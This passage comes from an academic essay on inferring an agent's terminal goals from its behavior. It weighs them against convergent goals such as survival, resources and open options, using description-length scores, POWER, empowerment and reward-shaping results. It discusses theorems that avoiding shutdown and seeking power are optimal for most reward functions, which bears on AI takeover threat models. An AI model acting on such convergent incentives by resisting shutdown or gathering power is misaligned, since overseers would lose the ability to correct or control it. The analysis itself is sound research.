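This result depends heavily on the assumption that the pattern is incompressible. If the band simply alternates red and white, 5 bits might be enough to describe it. K(T) is then 20 and S(T) is 80, far higher than the wool's score. In general, if the pattern takes d bits to describe, S(T) is 85 − d, so T wins whenever d is below 55. For that, the pattern would have to be only slightly more regular than a list of coin tosses.

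This limits the example, since few human goals are as arbitrary as a sequence of coin tosses. For example, a photograph of a farmhouse shows walls that meet at right angles and windows that repeat, so someone restoring the house to match the photograph makes many choices that follow from a few facts about the building.

Tolerance, by contrast, lowers S(T). Suppose the weaver would be equally content with any band that has at least 55 rows right. About 6 million possible bands qualify, so even a perfect band counts for only about 37.5 bits of success on top of the wool. The goal still has to specify the pattern the rows should resemble, so S(T) falls to about 2.5, or slightly less once we include the bits needed to state the tolerance. People are often flexible about the details of what they want, which makes their goals easier to satisfy but not necessarily shorter to state.

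### The contrived goal does just as well

T is suspicious under the uniform prior because a contrived utility function that rewards doing exactly what the weaver did scores about the same. Both functions give 1 to the same sequence of 100 choices and 0 to every other sequence. The contrived function's description, "take forty skeins, then weave these rows", is also about 75 bits long, so both score about 25. The observer therefore can't tell a weaver who wants the band from one who wants to go through exactly these motions.

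The uniform prior causes this problem, and it also favored the contrived goal in the prospector's case. Under this prior, taking forty skeins in a row has about a one-in-a-trillion chance, so it counts as 40 bits of success, but describing the run takes only a few bits. Any goal whose description includes the run gains the difference in score, whether or not the goal makes sense as something to want.

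The contrived function gains this advantage only from predictable actions. Suppose the agent has N actions available at each step. Adding one more action to the function divides the probability of a lucky match by N, which adds log₂ N bits to success. If nothing helps to predict the action, writing it down also lengthens the program by log₂ N bits, so the two cancel. A commenter on *PreDCA* argued that the advantage grows without limit when N is more than two, but that argument counts each added action as one symbol and treats a symbol as one bit.

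Still, real behavior is full of predictable choices. Suppose the weaver also chooses each evening whether to sweep the floor, and sweeps it 1,000 evenings in a row for reasons unconnected with wool or weaving. Neither T nor I gains anything, but the contrived function gains almost 1,000 bits, because "and sweep every evening" adds little to its length. So the commenter's worry is sound for any agent with regular habits, even if the argument doesn't quite work as stated.

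### With a simplicity prior over policies

The usual remedy is a simplicity prior over policies, such as the Solomonoff prior. "Always take the wool" is a very short program. If it is 10 bits long, a policy drawn from this prior takes all the wool with probability at least about 2<sup>−10</sup>, so g(I) is at most about 10 instead of 40. The weaver's whole policy, "take the wool, then weave these rows", needs about 75 bits, so g(T) is at most about 75 instead of 100.

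The contrived function loses its advantage, as it should, but the scores of both real goals also fall to about 0. The wool loses 30 bits and the band loses 25, which removes the 5-bit gap between them. The result now depends on small constants that differ between programming languages.

The case for this remedy in the discussion of PreDCA is that a much simpler goal can do almost as well as the contrived one, because the only policies that serve the simple goal better than the agent does are too complex to have much weight. That is plausible if the goal is hard to achieve, but it fails for the weaver, because a very short policy takes all the wool. When a goal is this easy, a policy that achieves it takes only a few more bits to state than the goal itself, as when "have all the wool" becomes "take all the wool".

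The essay *Adaptation Executors and the Telos Margin* uses a similar measure, the complexity of an agent's behavior minus the complexity of its goal. An agent that makes paperclips despite every obstacle has an enormous margin, because its behavior is extremely complex and a program that recognizes paperclips is short. A pocket calculator has almost none, because the best goal we can give it is to produce the right answer for each input, and that goal is as complex as its behavior. Humans fall in between. The weaver, who scored high under the uniform prior, is close to the calculator on this measure.

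So there may be no fact about the policy's goal for the observer to find here. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), Kosoy says there is no canonical way to ascribe a utility function to a rock. She expects the inferred goal to stay roughly the same across programming languages only when the policy is highly agentic, meaning its best score is very high, so there is no such assurance for a policy whose best score is near 0.

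A commenter on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* gave an example of how little can be inferred from a simple policy, in this case one that always picks the same action. The commenter constructed two utility functions that both depend on the length of the unbroken run of that action and a matching observation at the start of the history. They convert that length into utility differently, so neither is a rescaled version of the other. Under plausible assumptions about the Solomonoff prior, the policy is optimal for both. The weaver's walk past the farms is similar, because someone would take every skein whether they valued each one equally or half as much as the last.

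The simplicity prior produces a tie because success in the example is too easy. Capable agents are interesting mainly because they do difficult things, so the tie does not show that the prior solves the original problem.

### Counting the cost of computation

To see what happens with difficult tasks, we can also count running time and memory, as Kosoy's measure C does. This would change little if the wool were still free, so suppose it is hard to get. The farms lie across a mountain range, the farmers bargain hard, and the weaver must plan the journey around the weather.

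Let the cheapest policy that gets all the wool cost h = 200 bits. Part of this is knowledge that the program has to contain, such as which passes flood in spring, and part is the time it takes to plan. A policy could save on planning by storing more routes, or save on storage by planning more, and 200 bits is the total for the best combination. If the policy prior halves a policy's weight with each bit of cost, g(I) is about 200, and

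S(I) = 200 − 10 = 190.

To make the band, a policy also has to contain the 60-bit pattern. It may need something more, such as skill at the loom. Let f be the number of bits that the weaving costs beyond stating the pattern. Then g(T) is about 200 + 60 + f, and

S(T) = 260 + f − 75 = 185 + f.

We have left K(T) at 75 and K(I) at 10 because we assume that counting skeins and comparing rows with a list take very little computing.

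| Goal | Easy weaving (f = 0) | Difficult weaving (f = 50) |
|---|---|---|
| Wool | 190 | 190 |
| The band | 185 | 235 |
| Do exactly what the weaver does | about 0 | about 0 |

We can rule out the contrived function because it takes about as many bits to describe as the policy itself. The wool and the band both score highly, as we would hope for a capable agent. The band wins when f is above 5, and the wool wins when f is below 5. The weaver's skill at getting wool doesn't change which one wins, because the 200 bits count equally for both goals.

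Because f counts only what the weaving adds to the policy, even a real craft might not exceed five bits. An agent that could plan the journey can probably plan other things too, and if the same planning method works at the loom, the policy doesn't have to include it twice. Generally capable agents may therefore have a smaller f than specialists do. A weaver who had learned only about mountains would have a larger f, because making the band would require a whole new body of knowledge.

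The way running time adds up also works against T. Kosoy's measure uses the logarithm of the total time, so if each doubling counts as one bit, a second task that takes as long as the first adds only one bit. If weaving added nothing but running time, it would have to take over 31 times as much computing as getting the wool to add more than 5 bits. This figure would be lower if each doubling counted for more bits, but then h would probably be higher as well. The lengths of two unrelated pieces of knowledge, by contrast, are simply summed. A difficult technique at the loom that takes 50 bits to write down adds all 50, unless the weaver already needed it in the mountains.

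### What decides the winner

In these calculations, the effort the weaver puts into getting wool doesn't explain why wool scores higher. The number of skeins cancels under the uniform prior, and the difficulty of getting them cancels when we count computation. Even if an agent spent 99 percent of its effort on the means, its terminal goal could still score higher if the remaining 1 percent were hard enough to account for in any other way.

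The end wins only if the agent's work toward it, beyond securing the means, adds more bits of success than the extra bits needed to describe it. With the numbers used earlier, buying and restoring the farm added only 10 bits of success, while the farm took 50 more bits to describe than the gold, so the gold won by 40 bits. The small gain fits a prospector who handed the photograph to a good builder. If the prospector had learned carpentry and restored the farm alone, and this had added more than 40 further bits, the farm would have won.

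There is some reason to expect the terminal goal to do badly in this comparison when the means is money or something like it. Money is useful for so many ends because it can replace other work. A weaver with enough money could give the pattern to a workshop, and then only the pattern and the order to weave it would still depend on the terminal goal. The 60 bits of the pattern cancel against its description, and the order adds very little. A resource's ability to replace other work therefore makes it worth gathering and also tends to keep f small.

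This argument is weaker for ends that money can't buy. Someone who gets rich to win a chess championship still has to play the games, and a desire for money doesn't easily explain years of chess training. The argument is also weaker when the end affects how the agent gathers resources, as when the pattern determined which four skeins to leave. A prospector who sold every nugget except those that matched the color of the gilding in the photograph would have given the neighbor a good clue about the end.

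T's score also depends on the goal. T does well if a short description of the goal determines many choices, which happens when the goal has a regular structure or the agent achieves it repeatedly. It does badly if the description is long and the agent uses it only once. A strong preference about a unique object, such as one farm as it looked in one photograph, is close to the worst case.

Finally, the result depends on when the observer looks. An agent that needs resources for its plan usually gathers them before using them, so for much of its life its record resembles the weaver's on the way home with the wool. At that stage T trails by the full 65 bits of its extra description, whichever goal would win in the end. If the weaver dies on the road, T stays behind because the record ends there.

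## Choosing the rival goals: survival, resources and open options

In the weaver's errand, only one thing was worth gathering, so the rival to the band was obvious. An observer of an unfamiliar agent has to choose the rival goals, and the natural candidates are the three convergent goals of survival, resources and open options. For each one, we need to know how long its description is and how well the agent's policy serves it.

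### How long the descriptions are

The goal of survival can have a very short description. In a model with a death state, the utility function only has to give 1 for each step outside that state and 0 for each step in it. Identifying the death state takes 3 bits if the model has eight states and about 20 bits if it has a million.

The physical world has no such label. A program that received the positions of all the atoms in the valley would have to find the prospector among them, and it would need rules for comas and lost limbs. If the agent could copy itself, the program would need a rule for copies too. Such a program could easily take more than the 70 bits we allowed for the farm, but the farm's description would also be much longer in a language of atoms. Our figures for gold and the farm assume a language that already has words for ordinary things, and "stay alive" is short in that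 language.

In Tarsney's treatment, a dead agent can't affect anything, so only one probability distribution over outcomes is still open to it. An observer can therefore define survival as having more than one distribution open, without describing the agent's body. This makes survival a special case of open options.

"Ounces of gold" takes only 20 bits because it names one substance. A goal of gathering resources in general needs a list, and five items at 20 bits each take 100 bits, more than the farm. The list also needs exchange rates, so the observer can tell whether trading a mule for a sluice leaves the agent better off. Money mostly avoids this problem because the market sets the exchange rates, which makes them facts about the world rather than part of the goal.

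Instead of listing resources, an observer could define a resource as anything that helps with many different goals. This definition is short, but applying it requires working out which things those are, which is again a question about open options. So the resource most likely to explain an agent's behavior better than its terminal goal does is probably money, or some single thing that the agent specializes in.

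### Two measures of open options

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define a state's POWER as the average value that an agent could attain from that state, over many possible reward functions R:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over R of [V<sub>R</sub>(s) − R(s)].

Here γ is the discount rate, so a reward k steps away counts for γᵏ of its full amount, and V<sub>R</sub>(s) is the highest total reward the agent can get from s. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and can't control that reward. The factor in front turns the total into an average per step.

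Suppose each state's reward is an independent draw from the numbers between 0 and 1. A state the agent can never leave has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one draw. A state has a POWER of 2/3 if the agent can either stay in it or move permanently to one other state, because 2/3 is the average of the better of two draws.

POWER takes only a few lines to define, but computing it requires finding the best policy for each of many reward functions. Kosoy's measure C includes this computation, while K does not. Suppose each doubling of the running time adds one bit to C, and finding one optimal policy takes 2<sup>40</sup> steps. An estimate from 1,024 sampled reward functions then adds 50 bits, 40 for the planning and 10 for the repetition. With the definition included, POWER's total could easily exceed the farm's.

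*Empowerment*, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005, is defined without reference to an agent's goals. It is the channel capacity from the agent's actions to later states, meaning the most information the agent could send, through its actions alone, to someone who sees only the state n steps later. In a deterministic world, this is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach in those n steps. When the weaver sits down at the loom with all the wool, there are 2<sup>60</sup> possible bands, so the weaver's empowerment over the next 60 steps is 60 bits.

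Empowerment can also be stated briefly but takes a lot of computation, since the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with n. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) lists two shortcuts from earlier work. One measures how widely the final states vary under a random policy, and the other learns a compressed representation of the states and estimates empowerment from it.

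POWER and empowerment can give different results. Turner and colleagues give an example in which empowerment depends on whether n is odd or even, so it never converges as n grows. In another example, two states have equal empowerment for every n, although only one of them lets the agent choose its near and distant future independently. POWER is higher for that state under their assumption of independent rewards.

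Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose a third measure, roughly the logarithm of the number of goals that someone can reliably attain. Without discounting, it is the base-2 logarithm of the sum of the squared probabilities of attaining each goal. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes gets 1 bit. Someone who can only choose between two coin tosses, with four different outcomes in all, gets 0 bits, because four times (1/2)² is 1. Empowerment is 1 bit in both cases, since the outcome always reveals which option the person chose. Heitzig and Potham designed the measure for AI systems that should help people without knowing what those people want, partly because they think human goals change and can't be identified from behavior.

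All these measures depend on what the agent is able to do, which may differ from what it knows how to do. Turner and colleagues point out that some policy has you choosing the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say you have the power to win. They therefore define a version of POWER that uses the best policy the agent *knows* for each goal. In their example, an agent has five possible final states with uniformly distributed rewards. Its POWER is 1/2 while it acts at random, 3/4 once it knows how to reach any of three states, and 5/6 once it knows how to reach any of the five. This measure is more sensible for real agents, but describing the goal now requires describing what the agent knows, so K(I) rises.

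### What most goals recommend

Turner and colleagues also prove that keeping options open is optimal for most reward functions, in a certain sense of "most". Their main example is a small graph, which we can picture as a house.

An agent in a hallway can switch itself off, go left or go right, and it can't return afterward. The right room has two chairs, and the agent can stay in either or move between them. The left room has one chair, where the agent can stay, and a ledge, which it has to leave after one step.

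If a reward function makes going left better than going right, we can swap the rewards of the two rooms, so that the left chair trades with one of the right chairs and the ledge trades with the other. Going right is then better, because the agent can do anything on the right that it could do on the left. Every reward function that favors the left therefore has its own partner that favors the right. So among all the ways of assigning the same set of rewards to different places, which Turner and colleagues call the reward function's *orbit*, at least as many favor the right as the left.

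We can calculate the exact shares when rewards are independent and uniformly distributed. The agent maximizes its average reward over unlimited time, and the POWER values are for γ close to 1.

| Choice | POWER afterward | Share of reward functions for which it is best |
|---|---|---|
| Switch off | 0.50 | 24% |
| Go left | 0.58 | 29% |
| Go right | 0.67 | 47% |

Switching off is optimal for slightly less than a quarter of reward functions, because it is one of four ways to stay in one place forever, and going back and forth between the left chair and the ledge is occasionally better than all four. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), a follow-up by Turner and Tadepalli, proves that in this graph avoiding shutdown is optimal for at least three-quarters of the orbit of every reward function. The majority can be much larger in richer environments. In the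 video game Pac-Man, perhaps only one reward function in a million makes it optimal to die immediately.

The original theorems assume that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent can see which one it is in, and that its policy is optimal. They also require that one option at the fork offer a copy of everything the other offers, and that the agent have no other way into either region. Turner and colleagues have a more widely applicable result for agents that maximize average reward, which requires only the long-run possibilities to match. However, it covers only where agents end up and doesn't address how they get there.

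The claim that optimal agents seek POWER is also not true by definition. Turner and colleagues describe a fork where one path leads to a POWER of 3/4 and the other to 2/3, yet the path with more POWER is optimal for only a third of reward functions. For the other two-thirds, both paths reach the best final state, but the high-POWER path takes longer. An optimal agent with one of these goals would therefore take the path with less POWER.

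Turner and colleagues only conjecture that agents who care enough about the distant future will tend to accumulate resources. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, by Benson-Tilsen and Soares, models resources directly, in a world made up of separate regions. At each step the agent allocates resources among the regions, and fixed rules determine how each region changes and what new resources the agent receives. Suppose the weaver cares only about the loom at home, but can send two skeins to a distant market and get five back. Trading there still helps the weaver make any pattern that needs more wool. The proof holds within a toy model, as *Walkthrough of 'Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals'* notes, and the weaver's trade depends on a rate of return that might not exist in another world.

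### How far power can rank an agent's options

Tarsney aims to be more general by assuming less about the world and about goals. An agent moves through a decision tree, and each branch leaves it with a set of *lotteries* (probability distributions over final outcomes) that it can still bring about. The agent's utility function is drawn at random. The draw can't favor any outcome in advance or rule out any range of utility functions, and the agent almost certainly cares about something.

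Tarsney then defines three strengths of convergence. A ranking of options is *weakly* convergent if such an agent is always at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked of two options as the lower-ranked one, *strictly* convergent if it is always more likely to choose the higher-ranked one, and *absolutely* convergent if it does so with probability 1. The strength depends on how we define one option giving more power than another.

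| Option A gives more power than option B if… | Convergence |
|---|---|
| A offers every lottery that B offers, and others too | Strict |
| A offers every lottery that B offers, with room to improve on each in every direction | Absolute |
| A offers more lotteries than B once we relabel B's outcomes | Weak |
| A offers room to improve on all of B's lotteries once we relabel B's outcomes | Strict |

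Absolute convergence works because, whatever the agent prefers, it can take the best lottery from B and shift a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one. An agent that gained more of an all-purpose resource might be able to do this. Tarsney calls the link to resources tenuous because it assumes that the resource helps with any goal.

Most real options fit none of these rows, because each opens some possibilities and closes others. Tarsney proves that no definition of power can cover all of them. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. Option A lets the agent rule out any one outcome and get a random draw from the other nine. Option B lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 3/12, leaving each of the others at 1/12.

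An agent that is happy with anything except one terrible outcome prefers A, which guarantees it a utility of 1, whereas B gives only 11/12. An agent that wants only one particular outcome prefers B, which gives it a 1/4 chance instead of 1/9. Both kinds of goal are possible, and the assumptions don't determine which is more common. So neither ranking A above B nor ranking B above A is convergent for every permitted way of drawing the goals.

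The observer can't yet use "power" as a rival goal, because POWER ranks states only relative to a chosen distribution over reward functions, and a different distribution can reverse the ranking. If the distribution puts all its weight on a reward function that rewards only being switched off, the off state has the highest POWER of any state in the house. The distribution is part of the description of I, so the observer has to count the bits needed to specify it.

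Tarsney's results are more informative about agents that could gain absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No other position is better for any goal, and near-absolute power is nearly as good. An agent with a real chance of getting it will usually be tempted, unless its prospects are already excellent or pursuing it would require a very large sacrifice. In a world of many competing agents, where even the most powerful agents must give up a quiet life yet still control little, convergence may be of little use in predicting what an agent will do.

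### Objections to the theorems

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow also assumes that an agent's desires are random, but finds no general bias toward survival, resources or power. In a one-off choice between two options, the agent is equally likely to prefer either. With three options, each has at least a 25 percent chance of being chosen. Gallow does find three biases: toward options that leave less to chance, toward preserving one's desires, and toward options that allow more choices later. The bias against chance can be mild, as in one example where the agent chooses among three options with probabilities of about 38, 33 and 29 percent.

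Gallow's conclusion differs partly because the agent can care about anything, including the choice itself. In the house, rewards depend only on where the agent is, so it can't object to the walk. An agent that wants to calculate pi might prefer not to take time off to gather resources, even if it could calculate more digits with them later. Gallow thinks a realistic model should allow such preferences. Tarsney's treatment of survival supposes that a living agent can get the same outcome as a dead one by doing nothing, which isn't true if the agent cares about the difference between being dead and being idle.

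Gallow also warns that some definitions make the value of power trivial. If "power" means being able to pursue your ends without giving anything up, then it is useful only in the trivial way that free birthday candles are. Tarsney grants that the first results are elementary but replies that they still imply that an agent may make sacrifices or take risks to gain power, in the sense of having more lotteries to choose from. In the absolute case, the agent will always accept a small enough risk.

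Thorstad criticizes the method of counting reward functions with an example that replaces the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of states where the agent only counts sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favor going there. A defender can reply that any sensible agent would see that all the sheep-counting states are much alike. Thorstad agrees, but argues that we then can't infer much about shutdown from the number of states either.

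The same problem affects POWER as a rival goal. If the observer describes Dreamland as nine states, and the agent can stay in any of them, Dreamland has a POWER of 0.9, well above the right room's 0.67. So an agent that avoids Dreamland may score well or badly on POWER depending on whether the observer describes Dreamland as nine states or one.

Thorstad also doubts that we can learn from permutations how an agent will behave. It isn't luck that someone values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100, rather than the reverse. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of options creates many more permutations that favor crime, but doesn't make crime more likely. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some members of an orbit may be more likely than others, and that designers try to choose good reward functions. Tarsney says that the results describe ignorance about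 an agent's goals, and that real agents' goals may not be random.

Turner has since become more critical of this work. In a note added in May 2023 to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, a post about these results, Turner says the post's narrow claims are correct but calls it "practically irrelevant to alignment" because it gives an unrealistic picture of the role of rewards in training. This objection applies less to the score, because its utility function is used to describe an agent's behavior, not to explain how the agent came to behave that way.

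### From most goals to one policy

Even if we set these objections aside, we can learn little about g(I) from the theorems, which count the goals that would lead an optimal agent to choose an option. To find g(I), we need to count the policies that would serve one goal as well as the agent's policy does.

These numbers can be very different. In Pac-Man, perhaps 999,999 in a million reward functions favor surviving the first move. But if only one of four directions is fatal, a player who moves at random survives that move three times out of four, so surviving it is worth only 0.4 bits. Survival has a high g(I) only if it is difficult or the agent keeps it up for a long time. Surviving a hundred such moves in a row would be worth about 42 bits.

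An agent also won't necessarily pursue the means consistently. Suppose an agent faces 20 forks, and at each one the option that gains more resources is better for 90 percent of goals. On average, the other option is then better for a goal at 2 of the 20 forks. Every goal could have exactly 2 such forks, in which case no optimal agent would gather as much as possible throughout. Turner and colleagues similarly warn that, in their own graph, the reward functions for which the left room has more POWER than the off state needn't be the same ones for which the right room has more POWER than the left.

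Small departures can cause large losses. When the weaver left a tenth of the wool, for example, over 40 percent of the bits were lost. The theorems don't limit how many departures a goal will lead to, or how much I loses from each.

The theorems also give equal weight to all permutations of a reward function, whereas a simplicity prior gives more weight to those with shorter descriptions. Some guarantee still holds, because swapping the two rooms lengthens a goal's description by at most a fixed amount. If that amount is 5 bits, each goal that favors the left room has a partner that favors the right with at least 1/32 of its weight. The goals that favor the right are then guaranteed only 1/33 of the two groups' total weight, rather than at least half.

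Economics offers a better reason to expect a close fit. Turner and colleagues cite *turnpike theory*, which studies why certain paths of accumulation tend to be optimal. In the standard case, an economy with a distant target does best by staying near the path of fastest growth for most of the time, almost regardless of the target, and leaving it only toward the end. Drivers on a long trip similarly take the highway most of the way, even if their destination isn't on it. If conditions favor growth, an agent like this would serve the goal "gather resources" very well for most of its life, until it leaves the growth path to reach its target.

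### What happens when the agent spends

How spending affects g(I) depends on how the observer words I. Suppose the weaver, after passing the 40 farms, also decides whether to use or keep each skein taken. Under the uniform policy prior, a random policy takes and keeps each skein with probability 1/4. The weaver takes all 40 skeins and then uses some.

| Skeins used | Bits for "wool held at the end" | Bits for "wool ever gathered" |
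|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 40 |
| 10 | 34 | 40 |
| 20 | 11 | 40 |
| 30 | under 1 | 40 |
| 40 | 0 | 40 |

If the two descriptions are about equally long, "wool held at the end" explains a weaver who hoards wool much better than "wool ever gathered" does. If the weaver uses a quarter of the wool, "wool ever gathered" is already the better explanation. A weaver who uses all the wool ends with none, so every policy scores at least as well on "wool held at the end", and that goal explains nothing.

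The prospector's gold is similar. We gave "ounces of gold held" 300 bits, which is reasonable if the observer counts the gold before the prospector buys the farm. After the purchase, that goal would get 0 bits, and only "ounces of gold ever gathered" would keep its 300.

The observer could also add up the gold held on each day. Suppose the prospector gathers gold steadily for ten years, spends it all, and lives on the farm for another thirty. The total is then only a seventh of what it would have been if the prospector had kept the gold. Someone who gathered a seventh as much, steadily over the same ten years, and kept it all would reach the same total. The longer the prospector lives on the farm, the less well this total explains the prospector's behavior.

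The result for survival also depends on how it is measured. Suppose a sentry stays alive through a long siege in order to hold the gate in the final assault, and dies there. The sentry scores very well on "days survived" but as badly as possible on "alive at the end".

Open options are the easiest of the three to lose, because using one usually closes others. The weaver begins the band with 60 bits of empowerment and loses one with each row, so by the last row no other band is possible. A weaver who never started would still have all 60. If the goal is "options open at the end", the successful weaver therefore gets the lowest possible score. If the goal is "most options ever open", the weaver gets a perfect score, but so does anyone who gets home with all the wool, so this goal scores 40 bits, the same as the wool goal.

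The score penalizes a goal for its length but not for its strangeness. Few people would care about having once owned wool, but "wool ever gathered" is about as short as "wool held at the end". An observer who tests only the more natural goal, "held at the end", would see the weaver use up the wool and conclude that the danger had passed. "Ever gathered" would still score 30, because it treats using the wool and keeping it as equally good.

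## What an agent's complete policy can settle

The weaver's goal is hard to identify partly because the records are incomplete. If the weaver dies on the road, nobody learns what the wool was for. Suppose an observer knows the weaver's complete policy, including what the weaver would do if the loom burned down, or if a stranger offered a finished band to anyone who left the wool alone. The observer could then rule out many more goals, but some would still fit the policy equally well.

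### Rewards that tie exactly

People who train learning systems often add rewards for progress, because a reward that comes only at the end gives the learner little guidance. These extra rewards can backfire. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes a cyclist who loses 1 point per step and gains 100 at the destination. If we add 3 points for each step in the right direction, a step forward gains 2 points and a step back loses only 1, so the cyclist does best by going around in circles forever. In a 1998 experiment, a learning agent that was rewarded for riding toward its goal but not penalized for riding away rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 meters.

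The remedy is to charge for lost progress as much as we pay for progress. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, give each state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*. An agent that moves from s to s′ then gets an extra reward of

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount rate. This is *potential-based reward shaping*. Over a whole history, each state's potential enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and the two cancel. Only −Φ(s₀) remains, where s₀ is the starting state. Every policy loses this same amount, so the ranking of policies doesn't change.

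Later penalties cancel the bonus. Suppose γ is 0.9 and holding a certain nugget has a potential of 10. The prospector gets 9 points for finding the nugget and then loses 1 point at every later step for holding it. After discounting, those losses add up to exactly 9. Ng and colleagues also prove that any other addition to the reward, apart from rescaling, can change the optimal policy unless we assume something about the environment.

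The potential can be any function of the state, including V, the value function of the agent's terminal goal T. If R is T's reward, the new reward is

R + γV(s′) − V(s).

In words, the agent gets T's immediate reward plus the change in its prospects. V(s) is by definition the average of R + γV(s′) when the agent takes the best action. So the new reward averages 0 for the best action and less than 0 for any other, and its optimal policies are exactly those of T. An agent with this reward wouldn't need to plan, since the best action is always the one with the highest immediate reward on average.

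If T yields nothing until the end, as with the farm, then until that point this reward consists entirely of changes in prospects. Someone who cares only about getting the farm has the same optimal policy as someone who enjoys each improvement in the chances of getting it and suffers equally from each setback, so we can't tell them apart even from a complete policy.

Watching the agent learn may not help either. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* compares a learner that receives shaping rewards with one that receives none but starts with matching estimates of each action's value. The two make the same updates throughout learning, and for a broad class of policies an observer could not tell them apart by their behavior. So a built-in liking for progress can be indistinguishable from an initial belief that progress will lead to reward.

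### Means as rough summaries of value

These exact ties are not much of a problem for the score. Over a whole history, the shaped reward adds up to T minus a constant, so g(U) is the same for both. The shaped version also can't be much shorter than T, because anyone can recover T from it. "Ounces of gold held", by contrast, is much shorter than the farm goal but somewhat less accurate.

We can think of the goal of getting gold as a rough summary of the value function for restoring the farm. During the ten years in the valley, the prospector's chances of restoring the farm depend mostly on how much gold the prospector has. The same is true of someone saving for a chapel or a ship. Their value functions differ in detail, but each rises with gold. A summary that fits all three can't mention the farm, the chapel or the ship, so it leaves out just the parts that take many bits to describe.

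Ng and colleagues use summaries of this kind to speed up learning. In one of their test problems, which Klassen describes, an agent has to collect four numbered flags on a grid in order and then reach a goal. The potential depends only on the number of flags collected, not on where the agent is or what it means to do at the goal. If the whole trip takes about 40 steps, the potential is −36 with no flags and −4 with all four. This is close enough to the true value function to be a useful guide.

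A rough summary stops being accurate when the agent's circumstances change. Once the prospector can afford to buy and restore the farm, more gold adds no value if the goal is the farm, but if the goal is "ounces of gold held", every extra ounce still adds value and spending any reduces it. A complete policy includes what the prospector would do at that point, so it can distinguish the two goals even if the prospector never finds that much gold.

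### When the routes change

Unlike its reward, the value of a means depends on the routes from it to the end. A small model illustrates how much this difference can reveal. The prospector spends each year at camp, at a gold claim or on the farm. From camp, the prospector can stay or go to the claim. From the claim, the prospector can stay, go back to camp or go on to the farm, and anyone who reaches the farm stays there for good. The reward is 0 for a year at camp, 1 for a year on the farm and x for a year at the claim, where x measures how much the prospector likes gold for its own sake. The discount rate is 0.9 per year.

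Suppose the prospector's policy is to go from camp to the claim and from the claim to the farm, and we want to find the values of x for which this policy is optimal. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) characterizes all the rewards for which a given policy is optimal. Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring a reward from behavior. A policy is optimal exactly when, in every state, its action leads on average to at least as much value as any other action, where value is the future reward from following the policy. Value is a weighted sum of rewards, so each comparison gives a linear inequality in the rewards.

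In the model, the farm has a value of 10 and the claim has a value of x + 9. Going to the claim is optimal if x is at least −9, and leaving it for the farm is optimal if x is at most 1. So the policy fits a prospector who is indifferent to gold, one who likes it nearly as much as the farm, and one who hates every day at the claim.

Now suppose someone else buys the farm, so the route from the claim to the farm closes.

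| Reward for a year at the claim (x) | Value of the claim, farm available | Value of the claim, farm gone |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 4 | −5 |
| 0 | 9 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 9.9 | 9 |

Now the prospector who hates gold stays at camp, and the one who likes it goes to the claim and never leaves. The indifferent prospector has no reason to go, and would stay at camp if the trip had any downside.

In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) consider an observer who can put an agent into a series of environments with the same states but different rules about which actions lead where. The agent behaves optimally in each, and its reward depends only on the state. They show that if the observer can choose any rules, a small, logarithmic number of environments is enough to recover the reward as fully as behavior allows.

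Our model suggests why so few choices are needed. Suppose the prospector can choose between the claim for life and a gamble that gives the farm for life with probability p and the camp for life otherwise. The prospector prefers the claim if x is greater than p. If we already know that x is between 0 and 1, setting p at the midpoint of the remaining range halves it with each choice, so ten choices narrow x down to a range about a thousandth wide.

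Amin and Singh distinguish ambiguity that experiments can remove from ambiguity that they can't. Experiments can't separate rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states from rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, because both lead to the same behavior in every environment. This ambiguity is harmless, like the choice between dollars and cents. Experiments also can't rule out a constant reward, because an agent that doesn't care about anything may do anything.

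An observer who knew a complete policy in our sense might not need experiments, because the policy already includes what the prospector would do after a history in which someone else buys the farm. In the theorems, by contrast, a policy usually gives only an action for each state under one fixed set of rules. If an agent notices when the rules change, knowing what it would do afterward is equivalent to watching it in a second environment.

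### Hesitation and patience

If an agent always takes the best action, we can learn which option it prefers but not by how much. We can learn more from an agent that sometimes errs, but errs less when more is at stake. A *Boltzmann-rational* agent chooses each action with a probability proportional to e<sup>βA</sup>, where A is the action's value minus that of the best action and β measures how reliable the agent is. Suppose β is 5 in the original model. A prospector at the claim who is indifferent to gold is then 90 times as likely to leave for the farm as to stay another year. If x is 0.9, this ratio falls to about 1.6, and the greater chance of staying shows that the prospector values gold.

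This works in a single environment only because we assumed that rewards depend on the state alone. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the exact condition for a closely related kind of agent. Rewards that depend only on the state are identifiable up to a constant if every shaping term with a non-constant potential would make the reward depend on the action too. If rewards may depend on actions, shaping is always possible, and no amount of data from the same environment removes the ambiguity.

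*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows how widely the rewards that explain a single policy can vary. It studies agents that maximize reward plus a bonus for keeping their choices random, so every action has a positive probability. For any such policy and any function v that assigns a number to each state, exactly one reward makes the policy optimal with v as its value function. The policy alone therefore gives no information about how valuable the agent finds each state.

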